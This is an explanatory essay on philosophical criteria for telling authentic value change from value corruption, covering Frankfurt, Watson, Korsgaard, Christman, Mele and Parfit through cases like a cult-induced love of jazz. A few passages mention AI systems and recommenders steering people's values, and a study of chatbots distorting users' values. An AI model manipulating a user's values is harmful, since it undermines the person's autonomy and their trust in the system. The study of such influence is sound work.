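# Authentic value change and value corruption: criteria for telling them apart, and whether they hold against persuasive AI

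## What distinguishes a changed value from a corrupted one?

People's values change over a lifetime. Someone who cared most about excitement at twenty may care most about security at sixty, and a convert may come to live by a faith that once meant nothing to her. People often disagree about which of these changes are growth and which are damage. Philosophers have studied the difference mainly as a question of autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life, while psychologists have measured how values shift with age, work and migration. AI researchers took up the question more recently. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop, so anyone trying to build them well has to ask which changes are legitimate.

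Authentic value change is a change in values that counts as the person's own. Value corruption can mean a change that leaves a person with values that are not their own, or one that leaves them with worse values, and people who use the word "corruption" don't always make clear which they mean.

### Values, wants and beliefs

A value, as used here, is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that values are bound up with feeling, apply beyond any particular situation, and are ranked by each person. Someone's values can therefore change in order without any new ones being added. For example, a man who has always cared about both success and kindness may start putting kindness first. A want is narrower and doesn't last. Drinking a cup of coffee satisfies the wish for it without changing the drinker's values.

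Values are harder to separate from beliefs about what is valuable. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala, 2017) starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing a thing requires four things: believing it good, being prone to emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and treating considerations about it as reasons to act. Many people meet only the first condition, such as those who judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature but feel no pull towards them. Kubala's character Rafael meets only the other three. He thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but while living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup he gets caught up in it. He watches the matches in pubs, learns about the players and minds when Germany loses, yet he still denies that football is a worthy pursuit. He may value the atmosphere of the tournament rather than football,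 in which case his interest should fade when it ends. If it doesn't, Kubala concludes that he values football without believing it valuable. In that case, his values have changed without any change in his stated opinions.

A change of value also differs from a change of mind about the facts. Suppose a woman stops eating meat after learning how farms treat animals. She may have cared about animal suffering all along and not known how much of it her meals involved. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, separates the probabilities a person assigns to states of the world from the utilities she assigns to outcomes (numbers for how much she wants each one). An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she assigns a utility of 5 to meat from an animal that lived decently, −10 to meat from an animal that suffered,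 and 2 to lentils. When she puts the chance of suffering at 10 per cent, the expected utility of meat is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5, so she eats it. When she puts the chance at 90 per cent, it falls to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.5, so she chooses lentils, even though her utilities haven't changed.

A second woman has known about the farms for years and has always put the chance of suffering at 90 per cent. She used to rate meat at 5 whether or not the animal had suffered, so she ate it. Then she comes to care about animals, and her rating for meat from animals that suffered drops to −10. The expected value of meat falls to −8.5 for her too, and she also chooses lentils. Only the second woman has changed a value, but an observer couldn't tell this from what the two women eat.

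A sceptic might claim that every apparent change of value is really like the first woman's. In *1. Premise one*, part of a series of posts on value change and AI, Nora Ammann (2023) considers Garry, who learns to love poetry. The sceptic could say that Garry only ever valued pleasure and has found a new way to get it. Ammann replies that anyone can posit a deeper constant like this behind any change, so it explains nothing. Knowing that Garry pursues pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. She also proposes, as a mark of genuine change, that the person could have developed differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If the early dislike is compatible with both, neither adult value was already fixed in childhood.

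Disputes about corruption concern values like pacifism and love of poetry, which plainly do change, so this reply is sufficient here even though it doesn't prove that nothing in a person stays fixed. Sometimes people replace one value with another or add a new one. Other times they refine a value they already had, as when someone who took honesty to mean not stating falsehoods decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

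### One value, three histories

Ammann describes cases in which the same value arises by different routes. In one, Daniel finds jazz boring and has slept through parts of a concert a friend took him to, but he has an inkling that there is something in it he hasn't grasped. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles at first to pay attention, but ends up loving jazz as much as his friend does.

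Elsa also begins with no appreciation of jazz and comes to love it, but in her case the cause is a cult that venerates jazz. The cult gets its members to do the same by coercive persuasion, using psychological techniques and psychoactive substances.

Finley neither likes nor dislikes jazz. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos a platform shows each user, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

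Most people will find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's disturbing. Loving jazz is harmless, so the problem with Elsa's case must be how she came to love it. Ammann distinguishes the cases by how far the person steers the change and can still correct its course. Finley's case is hard to classify. Finley wasn't looking for anything, the recommender serves its owner's commercial interests, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged Finley, and the pressure was far weaker than what the cult applied to Elsa. Ammann treats the case as a mixture of the acceptable and the unacceptable, which seems right.

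Jazz is an innocuous thing to come to value, though, which makes it easier to focus on how Daniel's values changed. Suppose he had instead had an inkling that there was something to be said for despising foreigners, and spent several weeks of attentive effort learning to do it. Many people who were happy with the original Daniel would no longer be, even though the process is the same.

### The problem of the vantage point

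It is hard to judge a change in someone's values by asking them whether it was good, because the change itself gives them a different standard for answering than they had before.

Almost any change in a basic value looks like a loss by a person's old values, because the person will later spend time and money on things they used to care less about. A committed bachelor who foresees that fatherhood would make him put his children above everything else can fairly describe this as the end of most of what he lives for. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes parents of roughly this kind, who were fairly indifferent to the prospect of a child and then came to value the child above almost anything. If the old self's objection were enough to make a change corrupt, their devotion would count as corruption.

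After their values change, people judge the change by their new values, so they usually approve of it. The parents are glad they changed, but so is Elsa, who now loves jazz and thinks the cult helped her appreciate it. A test that relies only on the later person's judgment will approve any change thorough enough to alter the standards that person judges by, so more thorough manipulation is more likely to pass.

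A compromise between a person's earlier and later values doesn't obviously help. A post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog gives the example of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns eighty. Someone who loves Disney World now, and considers only that, will pay a high price for the pass, although they will probably care very little about it at eighty. The post raises the possibility of a compromise between the two valuations, and the question of how to reach one. A rough average might be tolerable for Disney World. For Elsa, it would give the values the cult instilled in her as much weight as her earlier ones in judging whether the cult harmed her.

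In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who decides in advance that losing his ideals would be corruption. The man is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in some years' time. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. She refuses because she believes she owes her promise to the younger man, who is no longer there to release her from it.

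Parfit approves of the wife, but Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, thinks the reasoning behind this approval undermines itself. If the older man is a different self whom the younger man's commitments cannot bind, then the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. If they are close enough for the signature to count, the older man should have some say in releasing his wife from her promise. Beck also points out that the Russian has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man. Beck is criticizing Parfit's view of promising, but the objection also applies to judgments about corrupted values. When the young Russian calls his future self corrupted, he shows that he would hate to have the older man's values, but not that those values aren't the older man's own.

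The wife is not a neutral judge either. As Beck notes, some twenty years have passed for her too, and she may have changed as much as her husband has. Outsiders face a milder form of the same problem, because they need some set of values to judge whether the change was for the better, and they will most likely use their own.

### Not one's own, or worse

A process criterion is attractive because it seems to avoid these problems. It looks only at how a value came about or how the person holds it, whereas a content criterion looks at whether the value itself is good or correct. Under a process criterion, someone who dislikes jazz and someone who loves it could agree that Elsa's cult wronged her.

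The two kinds of criterion roughly match two complaints that people make when they call a value corrupted. "This value isn't really hers" is usually a complaint about process, and "this value is worse" is a complaint about content. Elsa's love of jazz is an example of the first without the second. The second can also arise without the first. A lawyer might notice that loyalty to old friends is slowing her career and, after a year of thinking, reading and arguing with people who disagree, decide that ambition matters more. Nobody has tricked or pressured her, and she could still change her mind. It is hard to deny that the new ranking is hers, but most people would say that she has become a worse person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes self-government in a way that allows for a starker case, in which someone who cannot tell right from wrong still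 governs herself.

A person can also acquire a better value through a bad process. Ammann, in the discussion under her posts, imagines a button that would make everyone in the world opposed to war. If only the process matters, pressing it is illegitimate unless it somehow works through each person's own self-direction. She accepts that drawback because she expects worse results from giving up the constraint. Someone who cares mainly about the content of the resulting values will want to press the button.

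Philosophers of autonomy have a version of the same dispute. Most of the influential theories put no restriction on what an autonomous person may value. Others hold that a person whose life is severely constrained by other people lacks autonomy, even if she chose that life freely and without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that theorists who take the second view may end up reserving the word "autonomous" for people whose way of life they already find acceptable. Under that view, a woman who enters a strict religious order after long thought would lack autonomy because of the life she chose.

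### What a usable criterion must do

A criterion must at least separate clear cases like Daniel's and Elsa's, but doing so isn't enough to make it useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction are paradigm threats to self-government, but disagree about why. A list of bad methods that included brainwashing would also sort the clear cases, but we couldn't use it to judge a new method.

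The criterion also has to allow for upbringing and education. Nobody chooses their first values, and circumstances go on shaping values long after childhood. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, reports that people typically come to care more about values they can easily attain and less about values whose pursuit is blocked. People in jobs that give them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Security and material well-being are exceptions, since hardship makes them matter more. Research by the psychologist Anat Bardi, cited in the Cardiff University post, suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the country they settle in. If outside causes were enough to make a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have an authentic one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral philosophy, any theory of basic,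 minimal autonomy has to cover most adults who are free of debilitating pathology and oppressive conditions.

But a criterion can't accept all upbringing as legitimate either. An education that took away a child's ability to question her own attitudes would, in effect, leave her under her teachers' control. Some of the ordinary adaptation that Schwartz describes is also troubling. In one of his examples, a woman in a society with strong gender stereotypes is likely to be rewarded for pursuing benevolence and sanctioned for pursuing power. If she comes to care a great deal about benevolence and very little about power, it is unclear whether this reflects her character or her situation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take such preferences at face value because, they argue, unequal power formed them. A criterion therefore has to distinguish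 authentic from corrupted change within normal life, which is probably the hardest of the demands to meet.

Finally, either the person or someone else must be able to apply the criterion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI chatbots, proposes rules for an outsider to judge when a chatbot has distorted a user's values. The rules exempt "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. They also exclude regret or confusion about values from another source, such as therapy or a religious community.

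A reader can often tell from a transcript whether a user argued back or drew a conclusion that the chatbot hadn't already drawn. But the only evidence that a change feels authentic is the user's word, and Elsa would sincerely say that hers does. Rafael poses the opposite problem, because he would sincerely report no change at all.

### What hangs on the verdict

Whether a value is judged changed or corrupted affects, first, whether other people should honour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that autonomy is closely tied to moral and legal responsibility and to equal political standing, and that it is a barrier against paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. If Elsa's love of jazz is her own, her family should support it and not criticise it. If it isn't, they may have grounds to step in. The judgement can apply to just one part of a person's life.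 An addicted smoker is autonomous in general but has lost control over one activity. Similarly, Elsa's love of jazz might not be her own even though her decisions about voting and money are.

A second question is whether to reverse the change. Public health bodies already try to change some preferences. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of preferences for smoking and other drug use, where health professionals consider intervention justified because they see these preferences as products of misinformation, addiction and exposure. Bioethicists similarly distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. However, reversal is itself a change of values, so it has to pass whatever test the first change failed. If Elsa's relatives locked her in a room and wore her down until jazz disgusted her, they would be repeating what the cult did.

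Blame is a third consideration, and it can diverge from the other two. Suppose Elsa left the cult twenty years ago, still loves jazz, and plays in a band, where she met her husband. Trying to take the music away from her would be cruel and rather pointless, and by now most people would treat it as hers. The cult still wronged her, but it is much less clear that anyone wronged Finley, even on the day the obsession began.

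## Is a new value mine if I endorse it on reflection?

One simple test of whether a value is someone's own is whether she is glad to have it after thinking about it. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement. The test is attractive because nobody else has to decide what she ought to value. It also explains why an addict who hates his craving might say that it isn't really him. The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*).

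### Three addicts

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, such as smoking a cigarette. Animals have these too, but people also have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person all the way to action that person's will, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him has a second-order volition. Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug.

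Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. All animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt then describes three drug addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom always give in. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. Because he sides with that desire, he can truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he didn't want the craving to move him. But Frankfurt holds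 that he takes it of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

On this theory, a desire is a person's own if she welcomes it, regardless of how strong it is or whether she could resist it. If a woman feels drawn to prayer but wishes the feeling would go away, the new desire isn't hers until she comes to welcome it.

### Judging and valuing

Watson thought that Frankfurt should have focused on what a person values rather than what she wants. His essay "Free Agency" (1975) illustrates the difference with a squash player who is losing badly. The player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no good at all in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a calm and honest moment, she would say make for a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they produce her judgements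 about what to do. She acts unfreely when something other than those judgements moves her.

Watson's account fits some changes of value better than Frankfurt's hierarchy does. Watson points out that people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. They often settle on a course they had no desire to take until then. Daniel suspected that jazz was worth his attention well before he felt drawn to it. Watson's account can also separate values from aversions left over from upbringing. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage. On Watson's account, that aversion isn't one of her values, even if she expresses it in moral language.

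However, people can also be attached to things against their own judgement without feeling that the attachment is alien. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes Frankfurt, who expected that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that it wasn't desirable for him to seek their well-being. He denied that this would mean he was alienated from his love. A less dramatic example is Rafael, who follows football although he thinks professional sport is a waste of time. Watson would have to say that football isn't among Rafael's values. Frankfurt can say that the attachment is Rafael's own as long as he is content to care about football, which seems the better description.

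Christine Korsgaard's version, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), owes more to Kant. A person who notices a desire can ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and Korsgaard thinks it does only if she can endorse it on reflection. The person decides by relying on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen. She could give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value the kind of being that needs reasons, and so must value humanity, in other people as well as in herself. This gives Korsgaard's theory some content that Frankfurt's and Watson's lack. Korsgaard allows that a gangster's sincerely held code binds him in a way, but she thinks he would have to abandon it if he reflected far enough.

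### What makes the endorsement mine?

If having a craving doesn't make it the unwilling addict's own, it is unclear why having a wish to be rid of it should make that wish his own. He may have picked up the wish from a frightening poster or a nagging brother. If the wish needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need the backing of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Watson's slightly different version of this objection to Frankfurt is that second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. A person might be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins.

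Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971 and replied that a person can identify "decisively" with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, he can properly say that no question arises about whether he wants to want that. Watson calls this arbitrary, and he seems to be right. If the commitment is only a refusal to ask more questions, it gives the man's second-order desire no special authority. If it is something more, then the commitment is what makes the desire his, and he could just as well commit himself directly to working, which would make the hierarchy of desires unnecessary.

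In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a total can stop because he is confident that another check would give the same answer. Likewise, a person commits himself wholeheartedly when he has no reservations and expects that further reflection wouldn't change his mind. This is a better reply because it gives him a reason to stop. But a sum has a right answer whatever anyone believes, whereas a person can check a value only against his other values. Getting the same result every time shows that his values fit together, but not that any of them are his. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) raise a more basic worry, that identifying with a desire may not produce even the appearance of consistency except arbitrarily.

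Frankfurt's later answer, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), was satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. Unlike a commitment, which a person makes, satisfaction is just a lack of any inclination to change. It seems to stop the regress because it adds no further attitude that would itself need endorsing, though Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, calls it questionable whether Frankfurt's various additions solve the problem. Satisfaction is also very easy to achieve. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, accepts that people may consent to their motives in "weary resignation", and he thinks that identifying with the contents of one's own mind is mostly the default. A prisoner who has stopped resisting her captors' ideology because she is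 exhausted could therefore count as satisfied with it. According to *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, critics often miss that Frankfurt was trying to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. But resignation is a very passive attitude towards one's own motives.

Watson and Korsgaard stop the regress by other means. Watson argues that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of her other ends, so rejecting them all at once would leave her with no point of view. At most, this shows that everyone must judge from some standpoint, not that a person's own standpoint is hers in any deeper sense. Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, makes a similar complaint about the search for what one "really" wants, since even those wants may simply have been given to the person. For Korsgaard, the regress ends in the value of humanity, which she thinks every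 reflective person must accept. Even if she is right, this can't distinguish a person's authentic values from her inauthentic ones, because the regress ends in the same place for everyone.

### Elsa endorses jazz too

All these theories aim to explain how a person's motives relate to each other at one time. Evanston distinguishes between governing *from* the self (acting from the self one already has) and governing the self (deciding what that self will be). She discusses Frankfurt's accounts among those that explain only the first. Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* likewise distinguishes the freedom to change what one cares about from freedom of action and freedom of the will. Authentic value change seems to need something like governing the self.

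Daniel and Elsa both love jazz and want that love to move them. Frankfurt holds that caring about something includes wanting to keep wanting it and being disposed to renew the desire if it fades. Both would put on a record if their enthusiasm dipped. Both would also include jazz if asked in a cool moment to describe a good life, as Watson requires. Loving jazz doesn't involve treating anyone badly, so Korsgaard has no objection to it.

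Elsa may even meet Frankfurt's standard of wholeheartedness better than Daniel does. He struggled to pay attention at first, and on some evenings he may still wonder whether he is only copying his friend. A competent cult removes such doubts. People whose values are changing for good reasons are often ambivalent for a while, and Frankfurt's standard counts this against them. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* rejects wholeheartedness as an ideal, arguing that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. Their claim is about well-being rather than authenticity, but if some ambivalence is healthy, its absence is poor evidence that a new value is a person's own.

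The general objection is that someone who can manufacture a value can manufacture the endorsement too. Watson illustrates it with *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions its citizens to like the lives it has planned for them. Those citizens might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. In a footnote, Watson concedes that the objection applies equally to his own essay. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, describes a person who does something terrible after others have brainwashed him into thinking it was the best thing to do. Many people would deny that he acted freely, even if he wanted his desire to move him to act.

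Korsgaard might reply that anyone who reflects far enough will condemn the cult, because it treated Elsa as material to work on. That is a good reason to condemn the cult, but Elsa could accept it and still keep her records.

Watson does have a way to catch temporary distortions. He notes that some desires make a person judge their object worth pursuing, but only while the desire lasts. Drink and drugs can have the same effect. In a cool moment, the person can notice the mismatch and regret it. Elsa's new judgement is permanent, though, so she never has a cool moment in which to regret it.

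### In defence of the engineered person

Frankfurt was willing to accept that an engineered value can be a person's own. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He writes that they may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt went further, holding that a person given an entirely new character by a manipulator is morally responsible for what that character leads him to do.

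Frankfurt's reason is that nobody makes their own character from scratch. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that they helped to cause them. For him, the test is whether a person now takes responsibility for her attitudes by identifying with them. If her motives are in harmony, he thinks she has all the freedom a finite creature can reasonably hope for, even if that harmony came from a long series of causes she didn't control or from blind chance. If genes, parents and luck can give a person values that become hers, it isn't obvious why a manipulator couldn't.

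This position is more humane than it first sounds. Elsa has to decide how to spend her evenings and her money, and she can decide only with the values she has now. If her family declare that her love of jazz isn't hers, they will probably end up deciding for her. Frankfurt's footnote lets them blame the cult while accepting that her tastes are her own. He also thinks that people can stop being responsible for an inclination's continued presence by renouncing it and struggling against it, even if they brought it on themselves. If Elsa learned how the cult worked and rejected the love of jazz it had given her, that love would no longer be hers, however strongly she still felt it.

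The way out only helps someone who can still take it, and a thorough manipulator would make sure she couldn't. Frankfurt, who is mainly concerned with freedom and responsibility, makes a good case that Elsa's love of jazz is hers *now*, but a theory of value change also needs to settle whether the change was hers. Daniel brought about his own change, while the cult brought about Elsa's, and a theory based only on current attitudes can't distinguish two people whose attitudes are now the same. Philosophers such as Alfred Mele and John Christman therefore add conditions about how the person acquired the value.

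### Asking the earlier self as well

Another option is to keep endorsement as the test but ask the person at more than one time. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist signs away his future estates and condemns his later self in advance, while the older man presumably thinks that he has grown up. Frankfurt observes that people who care about something try to keep themselves caring, which explains why the young man signed.

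An earlier self's endorsement can't decide whether a change of values is corruption just because that self came first. If it did, the Russian's loss of his ideals would be corruption, but his socialism could be too. If at twelve he looked forward to being master of the estate, and would have been appalled to hear that he would give it away, then by the same rule becoming a socialist corrupted him. To count only the later change as corruption, we would need another reason why the man of twenty-five gets to judge the man of fifty while the boy doesn't get to judge the young man.

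If the later self decides, the Russian landowner's change is authentic, but so is Elsa's. A natural alternative is to require both selves to endorse the change. Daniel passes because he set out to understand jazz and is glad he did. Whether Elsa passes depends on what her earlier self has to endorse. Before she met the cult, she didn't appreciate jazz but had nothing against it, so she passes if her earlier self only has to accept the new value. But she would have objected to the drugs and the coercion, so the requirement also has to cover how the value changes. Elsa then fails, and so does the landowner, who refused in advance and in writing.

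Requiring both the earlier and the later self to endorse a change also rules out many changes that seem authentic. A committed bachelor who becomes a devoted father would have refused the change beforehand. So would a man whose parents taught him to despise foreigners, but who loses his contempt after working alongside some of them for ten years and getting to know their families. At twenty he would have called this weakness, and he would have avoided the job if he had known how it would change him. Most people would think that he has improved, and that his new respect for his colleagues is his own.

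The rule can even reject recovery from corruption. Suppose an old friend spends a year talking with Elsa about the cult, without pressure, and she gradually comes to see it as her friend does and leaves. At the start of that year Elsa was a loyal member and would have refused to let this happen. The rule therefore rejects her leaving the cult, just as it rejected her joining. It protects whatever values a person has when we apply it, even if a manipulator gave her those values.

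A milder rule would ask the earlier self to accept only the kind of process that changed the value, not the new value itself. The young Russian may have feared that comfort and rents would wear down his ideals, but he might still have agreed that he should change his mind if he learned that peasants who received land this way usually lost it to moneylenders within a few years. The document he signed doesn't distinguish between these two causes. If it did, his wife would have to find out why he had changed before deciding whether to refuse him.

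This version permits more growth, at least for people who already have sensible views about how their minds should change. It is less help to the man who despised foreigners, because his parents probably also taught him to distrust anyone who befriended foreigners. Elsa's cult could do the same by teaching its members that doubts are a sickness spread by old friends. She would then reject in advance the conversations that might have helped her leave.

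## Does it matter how I came to hold the value?

On a historical account, a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way, so Daniel's love of jazz can be his own even if Elsa's isn't hers. It is hard to say what the right way is.

Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's idea that people make desires their own by identifying with them, and added a condition on how that identification comes about. Vice (1999) sets out his two requirements in *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature*. The person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, which Dworkin calls authenticity. She must also have procedural independence, meaning that no influence has made the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". Elsa identifies with her love of jazz, but she lacks procedural independence because the cult's drugs and pressure produced that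 identification.

That verdict is easy to reach because everyone already agrees that drugs and coercive persuasion are alien influences. Dworkin's condition is much less help with Finley, whose love of jazz came from a recommender system. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) requires authentic values to have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. This leaves a similar gap, because we would still need to know whether the recommender manipulated Finley or only showed Finley good videos.

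### Would she have resisted?

John Christman's solution was to let the person herself settle which influences are objectionable. He stated his conditions for desires in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and extended them to values and character traits in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original wording. Applied to a value, the conditions are:

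- The person did not resist the value's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not arise under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

On Christman's account, a value can be someone's own even if she didn't choose it. Suppose a man takes a job in a hospice for the pay, and over several years comes to care more about patience than about getting ahead, without ever deciding to change. The value is still his if he would have let the change continue had he noticed how the work was affecting him.

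Daniel passes easily because he noticed his taste changing and kept going to concerts. Elsa fails because, even if she didn't resist, drugs and pressure were impairing her reflection at the time. Finley never thought about what the videos were doing, so the verdict depends on how Finley would have reacted after noticing. The love of jazz is Finley's own if Finley wouldn't have minded and would have kept watching, but not if Finley would have felt used and closed the app. This result seems sensible, because people differ in how much they mind a recommender steering them.

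The test fails when the same influence produces both the value and the lack of resistance. Suppose Elsa's cult instead uses no drugs or threats for the first year, and teaches her only that good taste comes from devotion to a teacher. Once she believes this, it starts teaching her to love jazz. Elsa can see what is happening, but she doesn't resist because she now thinks this is how taste ought to form. She is thinking clearly and reasoning consistently, so her love of jazz passes the test.

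Christman could apply the test to the earlier lesson about devotion. But if the cult moved slowly enough, Elsa may not have resisted that lesson either, since each step looked reasonable by the standards she had learned in the previous one. He could also say that the lesson inhibits self-reflection, which is plausible if the cult taught her never to question a teacher. But if the cult only changed what she found objectionable, it did what every upbringing does, and Christman can't count that as inhibiting self-reflection.

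Christman conceded two other problems in a footnote. What a person would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as who explained the recommender to Finley and in what tone. People can also be glad to have something but hate how they acquired it. His example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates his crotchety old teacher's techniques. That pupil would have resisted, and probably did, yet it would be odd to say that his love of playing isn't his own.

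Christman later changed the test, and *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains the fullest version. The person now imagines reflecting on the value at length, knowing how she came by it. The value is autonomous only if she would not then be alienated from it. Alienation is stronger than disapproval, because it requires her to feel and judge that the value has no place in any account of her life she could accept. The pianist passes this test because he can resent his teacher and still want to play.

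The new test handles thorough manipulation worse than the old one. Weimer (2009) objects in *Beyond History* that the person's present psychology determines how she would respond to her history. If the cult manipulated Elsa thoroughly enough, she could read a complete record of the drugs and the pressure and conclude that she was lucky, in which case she wouldn't be alienated from jazz. Christman's original test at least gave some weight to what she would have thought while the change was under way.

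The revision also requires a lot of self-examination, even if it is only imagined. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts of this kind seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele thought the history itself matters, whatever the person would think of it. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, he describes two philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. The dean wants Beth to be more productive and hires brainwashers to study Ann. They secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. When she reflects on her new passion for work, she endorses it completely.

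Weimer argues that Beth need not have a hidden defect that Ann lacks, such as an inability to question her new values. The brainwashers can leave her capacity for reflection intact and make the new values so central to her identity that she judges everything else by them and seldom questions them. Many people with ordinary histories treat their deepest values the same way. If nothing internal distinguishes Ann from Beth, then either both are autonomous or the difference lies in their histories.

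Mele concludes that a value isn't authentically a person's own if she is compelled to have it. In one form of compulsion he describes, the value comes about in a way that bypasses her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally, and the bypassing leaves her practically unable to shed the value. Roughly, as Mele puts it elsewhere, she can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much during the period in question. Ann used her capacities in becoming a workaholic, but the brainwashers bypassed Beth's and left her practically unable to shed the value they instilled.

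There are two exceptions. The brainwashing wouldn't count against Beth's new values if she had arranged it herself. It also wouldn't count against them if she had, now or earlier, other attitudes that would support her identifying with those values. This second exception wouldn't apply if those other attitudes came from bypassing she hadn't asked for and she couldn't shed them.

Daniel passes Mele's test because his own weeks of listening changed his taste. Finley probably passes too. The recommender chose the videos, but Finley could still judge the music, and people can usually drop an obsession that is only a few weeks old. Elsa's case is surprisingly unclear. The drugs bypassed her capacities, but if she could leave the cult and lose interest in jazz within a few months, she isn't stuck with it. If she had always wanted to broaden her taste in music, the second exception might apply as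 well. Mele's conditions are meant to be sufficient for compulsion, so if Elsa's case doesn't meet them, her love of jazz still might not be her own, but the conditions don't explain what is wrong with it.

### Values a person can't give up

A value can be a person's own even if they are unable to give it up. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children. Weimer thinks it reasonable to count such values as their own.

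A good history is not enough either. Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she realised and judges that she should stop, but she can't get rid of the craving. She used her own capacities to acquire the desire, so nobody bypassed them, but the desire no longer seems to be under her control.

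Mele earlier proposed that a desire stops being autonomous when a person rationally judges that she should shed it and can't. Weimer thinks this is too weak. He imagines another researcher who has enough willpower to quit, but whose addiction keeps her from ever seriously considering whether she should. She passes Mele's test because she never judges that she should quit. Weimer would therefore require a person to be able to recognise when something calls for rethinking a value, as well as to act on her conclusion. Luther would fail this requirement if he couldn't take in reliable evidence that the passages he relied on were forged.

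Weimer's addition helps with Elsa's case. She may be able to lose interest in jazz, but that ability is of little use if the cult has made sure she never thinks to question her interest. The drawback is that a value with an impeccable history can still stop being a person's own later, so anyone judging it would have to look at the present as well as the past.

### Sally's bad day

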